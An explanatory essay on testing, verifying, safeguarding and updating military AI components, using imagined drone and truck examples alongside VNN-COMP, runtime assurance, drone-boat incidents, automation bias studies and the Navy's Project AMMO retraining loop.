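Suppose each of 100 pixels in a photograph can become one level brighter, one level darker or stay the same. That gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and no team could test them all. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every one of them. In its commonest form, it takes a network f, an image x and a small limit ε, and tries to show that

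f(x′) has the same label as f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

Verification tools can use ranges to prove that an image's label won't change. They start with the range of each pixel and work out the range of every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the scores. If the lowest possible score for "ambulance" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the label cannot change within those pixel ranges.

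The difficulty is that the ranges come out too wide. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose the lead of "ambulance" over its nearest rival is

0.3 + ReLU(z) − z, with z between −1 and 1.

If a tool treats the terms separately, it has to allow for ReLU(z) being 0 while z is 1, which would make the lead −0.7. That combination is impossible, because ReLU(1) is 1. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. When z is zero or positive, the two terms cancel and the lead is exactly 0.3. When z is negative, ReLU(z) is zero and the lead is 0.3 − z, which is more than 0.3. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Good tools can settle most cases in large groups, but this growth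 is still the main reason large networks are hard to verify.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of an annual competition in which researchers compare their tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Seven tools completed the evaluation, on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations on a graphics processor with the kind of splitting shown above. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

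The placings show which tools are strongest but give little idea of how much each can verify, because the best tool on each set of problems scores 100 even if it solved only a few of them. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. A seventh competition was due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the placings may have changed.

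The Department of Defense cites a tool that in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units, and notes that language models are orders of magnitude larger. Tools have improved since, and what they can handle depends on the network's structure and the property being checked as well as the number of units. NNV, a 2025 competition entrant, included a method that handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An army could reasonably seek proofs for a small network that steers a drone or for limited properties of its detector, but it should not expect a proof for its language model.

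A proof also covers only small changes to particular photographs, and a shadow across the bonnet or a fall of snow changes an image far more. If the model mislabels the original photograph, the tool may prove that it mislabels all the slightly altered versions too. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

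Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the drone's chip rounds numbers, so the network can behave differently on the drone than in the proof. A similar problem arose in the competition, where some tools reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of the standard software for running the networks. The organisers discarded the reported outputs and recalculated them all. A proof about the army's original 16-bit network does not carry over to the 8-bit version on the drone, so the team has to verify the 8-bit version, preferably with a tool that accounts for rounding.

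A proof that a network's label for one image is stable also does not show how a system behaves over time. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition for closed-loop systems, in which a network's output changes the situation it meets next. Proving that a drone never comes within ten metres of a mast during a whole flight, for example, requires a model of the drone's motion as well as the network.

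### Agreeing on what to test

All of these methods need a more specific requirement than "it should work in winter". The unit that will fly the drone knows what that means, but the developers may work for a different company and may never have seen the operating area. Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), a process and set of tools from the Software Engineering Institute, requires the two sides to negotiate the requirements.

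*MLTEing Models* (2023) describes a process in which developers and the model's future users first agree on the quality they need, and the developers improve the model until it beats an agreed baseline. Both sides then negotiate again about matters beyond accuracy, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. The developers test for these too, and software produces a report that everyone can read. Holding the second negotiation later makes sense because by then both sides know roughly what the model can do.

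*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) turns requirements into tests by using quality attribute scenarios, a method from software architecture. Each scenario describes a concrete event, the circumstances, the response the system should give and a measure of that response. The army's requirement might become: "When the drone photographs an ambulance over snow in daylight, the 8-bit model reports a launcher in fewer than 1% of scenes, at 95% confidence." MLTE records the agreed scenarios on a form called the Negotiation Card and offers a catalogue of example tests.

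Once the requirement takes this form, the parties can see that testing it takes 299 independent scenes of ambulances in snow, and that the army has 40. Forty scenes without an error would rule out only error rates above 7.2%. The army can pay for more flights, accept the weaker figure or keep a person in the decision whenever there is snow. It is much better for the parties to argue about this before signing the contract than after the test.

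A later addition, the *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), gives the negotiators a list of qualities to consider. It is meant especially for projects where separate teams build the model and the system, or where data scientists have little experience with such requirements. The paper lists a larger evaluation and a user study as future work, so the method is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that it produces better systems.

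### One claim, its evidence and what would defeat it

The army now has a perfect score on 299 scenes, some metamorphic checks, a search, a simulation and a proof about small changes. These results do not combine into a single number. Kapusta and colleagues propose organising such material as an argument, called an assurance case. Every system's case starts from the same top-level claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Developers divide this into narrower claims, state what evidence each one needs, and gather that evidence through repeated rounds of assessment and improvement until the people responsible accept the case.

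One purpose is to bring together specialists who normally work apart. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Each group finds its own area acceptable, but neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

The framework does not set acceptable levels of risk or performance, and the paper only outlines each step, without a worked example. For the army, one of the narrower claims might be that the drone reports an ambulance as a launcher in fewer than 1% of daylight scenes over the northern district.

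| Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| 299 ambulance scenes without the error | The scenes come from only a few flights, or one season dominates them |
| Metamorphic checks with rotated and dimmed images | The model turns out to be consistently wrong about one type of ambulance |
| A search in simulation that found no realistic way to cause the error | A live flight on which the camera and the simulator disagree |
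| A proof that tiny pixel changes cannot alter the label on the tested images | New weights, a new compiler or a different number format |
| Orders that restrict the drone to daylight and to the district | A commander who sends it out at night |

The right-hand column matters as much as the left because a team that has to write down what would prove it wrong is less likely to collect only favourable results. The army can also use that column to see what to watch for. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever somebody identifies a risk that the case did not cover.

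Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically, and they criticised the informal way in which engineers usually combine evidence. The army's case has a further weakness because several of its rows depend on the same photographs. If the local health service repainted its white ambulances olive green, the 299 scenes, the metamorphic checks and the proof would all stop supporting the case, because they all concern white ambulances.

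## What keeps a system safe while an unreliable component is running?

A careful assurance case can still fail in operation for a reason nobody foresaw, such as a health service repainting its ambulances. Engineers therefore also try to design systems that stay safe when a learned component is wrong. Their main method is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted mechanism checks the learned component as it runs and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit.

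In another imaginary example, the army uses driverless supply trucks. In each truck, a learned planner uses camera images to choose the speed and steering. It usually drives well, but no test can rule out that it will one day drive straight at a fallen tree.

### A simple controller behind a complicated one

In the 1990s, engineers at the Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance that let them install new control software on a running machine without having to trust it. An older, well-understood controller stayed ready and took over if the new one drove the machine towards a dangerous state. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems cites this work and shows a similar arrangement in which the component that is not fully trusted is a learned model.

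In the truck, it would work like this:

1. The learned planner proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. A monitor measures the truck's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It uses a laser rangefinder, so an error in the planner's image recognition does not affect it.
3. A switching rule compares that distance with the distance the truck needs to stop.
4. If there is enough room, the planner's command goes to the wheels. If not, a fallback controller ignores the planner and brakes.

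The rule can use more than distance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests checking whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output sharply. The guidebook calls the whole mechanism a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to intervene.

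### When the truck has to brake

If the truck travels at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a and needs a time t to react, it stops within

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

| Speed | Braking | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 1.5 s | 70 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 0.5 s | 90 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 15 m |

When the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, the monitor must act at least 50 metres before the obstacle. Each extra second of delay adds 20 metres to that distance. The delay includes the time to measure, calculate, send the command and build up pressure in the brakes. The monitor belongs on the truck because a radio link to the data centre could add any amount of delay.

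The 50-metre figure also depends on the truck keeping a steady speed until the brakes engage. If the planner could accelerate the truck at 2 m/s² during that half second, the truck would need about 54 metres. An obstacle moving towards the truck at 20 m/s would cover another 90 metres in the 4.5 seconds the truck takes to stop.

Measurement error and delay have to be considered together, as Ranjbar and colleagues argue for systems that divide recognition between a small network on board and a large one in the cloud. Suppose the truck had to estimate distance from camera images. The small network answers within the half second but may be wrong by up to 12 metres, so the truck must brake when the estimated distance is 62 metres. The large network is wrong by at most 1 metre but takes a second longer, so the truck must brake at an estimated 71 metres, which is more room than it needs with the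 less accurate network. In Ranjbar and colleagues' tests on autonomous vehicle benchmarks, a controller that combined quick, rough estimates with late, accurate ones kept closer to the intended path than a controller that used either kind alone.

### What engineers still have to prove

The truck's state is recoverable if the brakes can still stop it in time. The truck starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor lets the planner continue only if the truck will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the planner does in between. Otherwise, the fallback applies the brakes. The truck therefore always stays in a recoverable state.

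This proof does not depend on the planner's weights. If engineers replaced the planner with a random number generator, the truck would do no useful work, but it would still stop before the tree. They only need to prove properties of the rangefinder, the switching rule, the brakes and the delay, which are much simpler than a network with millions of weights. A complete proof would also have to cover steering, because a swerve can put a new obstacle in front of the truck.

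But the proof depends on its assumptions. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a general version in which engineers calculate every state the system could reach, given limits on measurement errors and on disturbances such as wind. The system is safe if none of those states is forbidden. If a neural network supplies the measurements, somebody has to justify the limit on its errors, so safety again depends on an unreliable component.

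A monitor and fallback also make testing easier. Suppose the army wants fewer than one collision in a million hours. Showing this directly would take about three million hours of driving without a collision. If the planner creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, the target allows the monitor and fallback to fail in one such situation in 1,000. The army can demonstrate that failure rate, at 95% confidence, with 2,995 staged emergencies and no failures. As with two recognition models, multiplying the rates is valid only if nothing, such as thick fog, makes the planner and its safeguards fail together.

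The Pentagon's AI guidebook lists what testers must verify about such an arrangement:

- The monitor can tell in real time when the learned model is dependable.
- The switch to the fallback, and back again, is timely and reliable.
- The fallback does the job adequately in the cases where it takes over.
- The parts do not interact in harmful ways.
- Everything works within the available power and cooling.

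Switching back too early can make the truck lurch repeatedly. If the planner regains control as soon as the truck has 50 metres of room, it may accelerate and trigger the brakes again. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only when there is more room, say 60 metres.

False interventions also matter. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the truck will brake hard for no reason about every three hours, with the rest of the convoy behind it. The guidebook also warns that the extra parts make it harder to diagnose why a system performed badly.

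### An aircraft flown by learned agents

The best-known flying example is the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can control it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that AI agents had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in little more than a second.

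The X-62A's control system disengages experimental software that exceeds set limits and returns control to a safety pilot. The pilots on board could also switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. This fits the Pentagon's view that runtime assurance permits more aggressive testing, because a bad version of the software doesn't have to destroy the aircraft. The flights are much weaker evidence that the agents are reliable. Even 21 flights with no interventions would rule out only intervention rates above about 13% per flight. The tests also took place in controlled airspace with trained pilots. Moreover, an aircraft can stay within its motion limits and still have picked the wrong target.

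### Limits that nobody can write down

Runtime assurance works well for limits on distance, altitude, speed or location, because a simple instrument can measure them. Even then, the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. For example, a truck may stop for tall grass it could have driven through because its rangefinder registers the grass as a wall.

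A monitor for the drone's recognition model would have to tell an ambulance from a launcher. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is military, so the monitor would need to be another recognition model, with its own weaknesses. Checking the first model's confidence would be simpler but unreliable, because confidence can stay high when the answer is wrong, as it did in the US Air Force's missile test.

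Engineers can still limit the consequences of a wrong answer. They can block a drone from flying within 300 metres of a hospital or releasing a weapon outside an approved area. They can give the language model in the data centre read-only access to a database. These limits do not protect an ambulance on a road inside the approved area, so the drone's answer there needs some other check.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

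One option is for the system to refuse to answer when a novelty detector flags an input as unfamiliar. A common detector, the autoencoder, compresses each input and then reconstructs it. Developers train it only on normal data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, and a large error triggers a refusal.

Ranjbar and colleagues describe a detector of this type for a self-driving car's laser scanner. It was right 90.2% of the time on driving data to which researchers had added artificial obstacles, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method, and it needed only 98 kilobytes of memory. However, a powerful autoencoder may also learn to rebuild unfamiliar inputs, and so fail to flag them. Another design adds a second network that learns to tell normal readings from abnormal ones. It ranked abnormal readings above normal ones more than 98% of the time.

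Even with such figures, a system can wrongly refuse many images. Suppose 1% of the drone's images are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 990 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the refusals are justified. The single-image detectors that Almansour and Tonguz tested on aerial photographs did far worse. Refusal also cannot help when the model gives a wrong answer for an image that looks familiar, as with the captured tanks.

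### Several models and one vote

The army could also run three recognition models and accept the majority's answer. If each model is wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

But suppose all three models were trained on the same summer photographs, and all three misclassify the snow-covered trucks that appear in 4% of images. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but if their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong just over 4% of the time. Adding two models has reduced the army's error rate by less than one percentage point.

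An experiment with ordinary software supports Littlewood and Strigini's warning about shared failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran a million tests. The versions were individually reliable, but they failed together far more often than expected by chance.

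Using different kinds of sensors helps more than running different networks on the same photographs. A thermal camera, for example, may detect a truck's warm engine under snow. To check a vehicle's position, Ranjbar and colleagues suggest comparing several satellite navigation systems with landmarks that the cameras recognise, and rejecting any position that would require an impossible acceleration. These checks make the vehicle harder to deceive, but deception is still possible. They cite research in which false satellite signals steered a vehicle off course most easily when it was accelerating or moving fast.

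The voting rule should also reflect which error is worse. If the drone reports a launcher only when all three models agree, it will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss 27% of launchers if each model independently misses 10%. Running three models may also take more power than a small drone's 15 watts.

### When stopping is dangerous

After a refusal, the system needs a safe action to take. A truck on an empty road can stop, but a boat that stops at sea becomes an obstacle.

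In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats off California when more than a dozen failed to carry out their missions. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which the critical blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025) quotes at length, the boats had rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them ashore until nine the next morning.

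The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril blamed a software fault, which it said had been fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also said the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

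These accounts do not establish that an AI component was at fault, since an ordinary configuration error could also make boats reject valid commands. The number of boats suggests a common cause, because a dozen unrelated faults on the same day would be very unlikely. A fail-safe that works for one boat can therefore create a new danger when the same fault triggers it across a fleet, and engineers need to test for that.

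TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a second accident that summer. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stopped boat and vaulted over its deck. The two boats came from the companies Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge attributed the accident to software failures and human error.

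A sensible safety rule can also cause harm in conditions its designers did not anticipate. In June 2025, a support vessel was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone switched into autonomous mode. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), which quotes Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, explains that this mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects. The boat could not do this under tow. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support vessel, throwing the captain into the water. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured.

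Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the operator did not work for it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

Designers therefore need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. For example, a boat could hold its position if it is in open water, move slowly out of a shipping lane if it is in one, or shut off its engine if it is under tow. Each fallback needs its own tests. According to the companies' statement in The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, a vessel using Lattice and navigation software from the shipbuilder HD Hyundai carried out emergency responses to system failures during a 3.5-hour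 demonstration in 2026. That demonstration alone cannot show how often such responses fail.

### People as the fallback

When no automatic check exists, designers often rely on a person to notice the error and take over. The Pentagon's AI guidebook requires testers to examine this fallback like any other, including the operator's attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

People tend to accept an automated system's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that pointed out events needing a response. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. The students were not professional pilots, but they had working instruments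 that showed everything they needed.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
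| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

An army that relies on its analysts to correct the vehicle model should therefore measure how often they correct it when it is wrong, because their overall accuracy would mostly reflect the cases where the model is right.

A human driver also needs enough time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but they may not understand the situation when they do.

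In the braking formula, a delay of 6.1 seconds increases the truck's stopping distance from 50 metres to 162, and a delay of 26 seconds increases it to 560. A remote operator therefore cannot replace the automatic brake. The truck should stop by itself, and the operator can then decide whether to drive around the tree.

Supervision works better when operators have practised with a system that fails. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 participants in which people who had met rare failures during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

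The operator also needs a working means of control, which the towboat captain lacked, and enough time for each machine. If each drone needs two minutes of help every 20 minutes, ten drones would occupy one operator completely, and two requests at once would leave a drone waiting. Five drones would leave half the operator's time free.

A useful check on the army's possible launchers requires information that does not come from the model. The analyst could judge the image before seeing the model's label, then compare the two and ask for another photograph if they differ. If the model sends 300 alerts an hour, one analyst has 12 seconds for each, which leaves little time to do more than agree with the model.

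## How are deployed models updated and approved again?

An analyst who rejects one of the vehicle model's alerts prevents one mistake. If the army keeps the image and the correction, it can train a new version of the model that makes the mistake less often. The new version needs its own tests and approval.

### From an alarm to a retrained model

Suppose the army's January check finds 74% accuracy, partly because of the snow and partly because the enemy has covered its trucks with white nets. The model then needs retraining on images that show the nets. Other causes of a fall in accuracy can be fixed without retraining, for example by wiping a dirty lens or reversing a bad camera update.

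The drones therefore have to bring back new images. The army needs a random sample to measure accuracy and hand-picked images of netted trucks for training, and it has to keep the two sets apart so that it doesn't test the model on images it was trained on. The US Navy is buying a similar arrangement for its ships. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), an article on an investment site, a $25 million contract puts a system that recognises nearby vessels on five destroyers, which will send selected clips ashore for retraining. Sending only selected clips saves bandwidth, but the selection should not depend only on what the model detected.

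Labelling can take longer than all the other steps. The analysts label 20 images a day, so 1,000 pictures of netted trucks take them 50 days. Ten times as many analysts could finish in five days, or ten days if two people label each image independently to catch errors.

The engineers train the model on the old and new pictures together so that it stays accurate in summer. Then they repeat the whole conversion for the drone, including calibration and the choice of a confidence threshold, and test the converted model.

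### What the new version breaks

The test team runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images, taken throughout the year.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,200 | 200 | 9,400 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Across 10,000 cases, the new version of a model is 95% accurate, up from 94% for the old version. It gets 300 cases right that the old version got wrong, but it also gets 200 wrong that the old version got right. These 200 errors are called negative flips, and the accuracy score doesn't show them because it reflects only the net gain of 100 cases.

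The two scores alone give little indication of how many cases broke. A rise from 94% to 95% could come from repairing 1% of cases and breaking none, or from repairing 6% and breaking 5%. If the two versions made unrelated errors, the new one would break 94% × 5% = 4.7% of cases. Successive versions usually find many of the same images hard, so the real figure tends to be lower, but the team has to count the broken cases to find it.

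It also matters which cases an update makes worse. Suppose 600 of the test images show ambulances. The old version labelled 3 of them as missile launchers, and the new one labels 15 that way. The rate of this error has risen from 0.5% to 2.5%, above the army's limit of 1%, even though the overall score has improved. Analysts who learned that the old version rarely made this mistake may no longer check for it.

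Small test sets make the comparison unreliable. With 1,000 images, the same percentages would give 30 repairs and 20 breakages. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, but it would very rarely produce one as uneven as 300 repairs and 200 breakages.

Engineers can reduce negative flips by starting training from the old weights instead of random ones, or by adding a penalty whenever the new version departs from an answer the old one got right. Both methods also tend to preserve some of the old version's errors. To find out how many flips come from chance in training, engineers can retrain on the old data with a different seed and count the resulting flips.

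### Trial, release and rollback

A version that passes these tests still hasn't been tested in flight. In shadow mode, the drone runs both the old and new models on live images and records both outputs. Only the old model's output is sent to the operator or acted on, so the new model's mistakes do no harm.

Shadow mode also reduces labelling. Images on which both versions give the same answer don't affect the difference between their scores, so analysts can find out which version is better by labelling only the images on which the answers differ. If the answers differ on 5.5% of 10,000 images, the analysts need to label 550. At 20 a day, that takes about 28 days instead of 500. They still need a random sample to measure accuracy itself, because the two versions may agree on a wrong answer.

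A small drone may lack the power to run two models at full speed. It could run the new one on every tenth image, or the data centre could run the drone's exact configuration on images the drone brings back. Neither trial shows what happens when the new model steers the camera, because its outputs would then affect which images the camera takes next.

The army therefore releases the new version in stages, first to 10 of its 200 drones, then to 50, then to the rest. As with the 299 ambulance scenes, the army needs about 300 flights for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears on one flight in 100. That takes 15 days if each of the first ten drones flies twice a day. Those ten should also fly in different places and weather, or the army will learn only that the update works in one set of conditions. Staging limits the damage from a shared fault like the one that may have stopped more than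 a dozen of the Navy's drone boats at once.

Rollback means returning to the old version, which is easiest if the drone still has it in memory. The drone can roll back automatically if the new model fails to start, runs too slowly or detects nothing for an implausibly long time. The army has to restore the old threshold and camera settings along with the old weights, or the drone will run a combination that nobody has tested. The old version still has the weaknesses that led to the update. If the new one fails in January, the army goes back to a model that does badly on netted trucks, and may have to restrict its use.

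### Several versions in one fleet

An update reaches a phone within hours, but many of the army's drones are out of contact for days. A 10-megabyte model would take about 22 hours to send over a link of 1,000 bits per second, so most drones have to wait until they land somewhere with a better connection.

Suppose each drone has a one in seven chance of a good connection on any day. The share still running the old version after t days is

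(6/7)ᵗ

After two weeks, this is about 12%, or 23 of the 200 drones. After 30 days, it is about two drones.

Frequent updates leave the fleet running a wider mix of versions. If the army released a new version every six days and each drone took the newest one available when it connected, just before each release about 121 drones would have the latest version, 48 the one before and 31 something older. Two drones with different versions could photograph the same vehicle and report different things. With the versions in the table above, one would be right and the other wrong on 5% of images.

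To interpret a report, the data centre therefore needs the threshold and error rates of the model version that produced it. Comparisons over time also have to account for the mix of versions in use, because an apparent rise in launchers could be due only to more drones running a version that reports launchers readily.

Withdrawing a dangerous version is harder still, because a drone that is out of contact cannot receive the order. The army could give each approval an expiry date, after which the drone stops performing certain tasks until it reconnects. A short expiry limits how long a bad version stays in use, but it also lets an enemy disable the drones by jamming them for long enough. A sensible compromise is to let a drone with an expired approval keep filming but block tasks where an error could kill someone.

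Each update also needs a digital signature, which lets the drone check that the file came from the army and arrived intact. Without one, an enemy could easily use the update channel to replace the model.

### A record of the ingredients

Suppose the army discovers that some of the "launchers" in its training images were plywood decoys. It needs to know which model versions were trained on those images and which drones carry those versions, and it can't learn either from the name "vehicle model, version 9".

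Software engineers already keep a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends it to the data and the training. For each version on the drone, the army's record would include:

- the training and test images, with the version of their labels and the people or company that supplied them
- the starting weights, training program, settings and random seed
- the finished weights, number format, compiler, confidence threshold and camera software
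- the test results, known limits and the name of the person who approved the release.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, identifies each item. Anyone can recompute the code, and a changed file will give a different one.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, explain that without such a chain, the owners of a failed targeting model may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned data, a tampered model or an untrustworthy component from another supplier. They may also be unable to return with confidence to a version that worked. However, a bill of materials identifies the data without showing that the labels are right, and a company that sells a large language model may refuse to disclose its training data.

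### Three ways to approve a change

The simplest policy is to approve one version and freeze it. The test evidence then always applies to the model in use, and nobody has to review updates. This can suit a weapon with a short life and a narrow task. With a frozen model, the army's drone is 78% accurate in a snowy winter and less accurate once the nets appear. The approval would stay in force after the conditions it was based on had changed, and no new document would record the problem. A freeze is also hard to maintain, since security fixes and camera updates change the configuration even if nobody touches the weights.

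Under the second policy, somebody approves every change. Reviewers can examine exactly what will go into service, including changes that nobody foresaw. But if the army takes 30 days to prepare its fix for the nets and the review takes another 60, a problem found in early January isn't fixed until April, after the snow has melted. Delay also gives developers a reason to describe a large change as a small one, or to bundle many changes into one submission, which makes faults harder to trace. Reviewers who face a stream of updates may start approving them without checking them carefully.

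The third policy is to approve a bounded plan of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the agency reviews both. The manufacturer can then make any change that stays within the authorised plan without a new submission. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts, which the army could adapt:

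| Part of the plan | What the army might write |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain on new images of the same types of vehicle, taken by the same camera in the same district |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Two people label each image. The 8-bit version must score at least 93% overall and 80% over snow, make no launcher error on 299 fresh ambulance scenes, and break no more than 2% of test cases. Ten drones fly it first |
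| Assessment of the effects | More training on snow could weaken the model in summer, so every update also has to pass the summer test |

A new camera, a new type of vehicle or a move to another region would need a separate approval. It is arguable whether this plan covers trucks under white nets, because it was written without camouflage in mind. A narrow plan can leave out a change that the army urgently needs, but broadening it risks permitting changes whose effects nobody has examined.

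Small permitted losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to lose half a point in any season compared with the version before it, ten updates could lose five points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore require comparing every update with the version the reviewers originally approved.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a model passes by luck. A model that makes the launcher error in 1% of scenes has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-scene test. If developers submit ten such models, each with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same scenes is worse, because developers learn which models pass them. Advance approval reduces waiting time, but each update still needs fresh test data, and the army has only 40 scenes of ambulances in snow.

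The FDA authorised an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for software that guides people as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Manufacturers document changes made under a plan in their own quality records, so outsiders can count authorised plans more easily than they can learn how often manufacturers use them or whether patients benefit. Medical devices also rarely face an opponent who changes tactics after each update. The plans are a good model for the army's routine retraining, but their use in medicine does not show that they would work in a war.

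### How quickly the Navy can update its mine hunters

The best-documented military update loop is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which maintains models that recognise mines in sonar data from underwater drones. These models need frequent retraining because seabeds differ. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a Navy request for research, reports that existing recognition software also performs worse in coastal waters because it cannot separate targets from clutter caused by sea creatures.

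The project's steps resemble the army's loop. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue page *Arize Ai* lists monitoring after deployment, sending data back, rapid retraining, compiling for particular hardware, validation and redeployment. According to ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, five software firms built the tools, while other organizations, such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the recognition models.

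The most quoted result, from an exercise in the autumn of 2023, is a 97% cut in the time needed to update a model. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time fell from six months to a few days. This is consistent with a 97% cut, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project, similarly told Bloomberg that the time to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week.

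The vendor's figures are less consistent. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post from the company that integrates the software, says that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, a case study, gives two weeks for each. A fall from 6 months to two weeks would cut deployment time by 92%. The figures may differ because of their dates or definitions, but they show that "update time" has no single meaning here.

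Much of the time saved seems to come from changing how new models are delivered. Domino explains that software updates used to follow the drones' hardware maintenance schedule. According to Bloomberg, the Navy had to take the drones out of the sea to install a new model, but now sends it by radio when they surface. A cut from six months to a week is therefore credible even without a great advance in training. An organisation that already updates its drones by radio would probably save less than 97% of the time.

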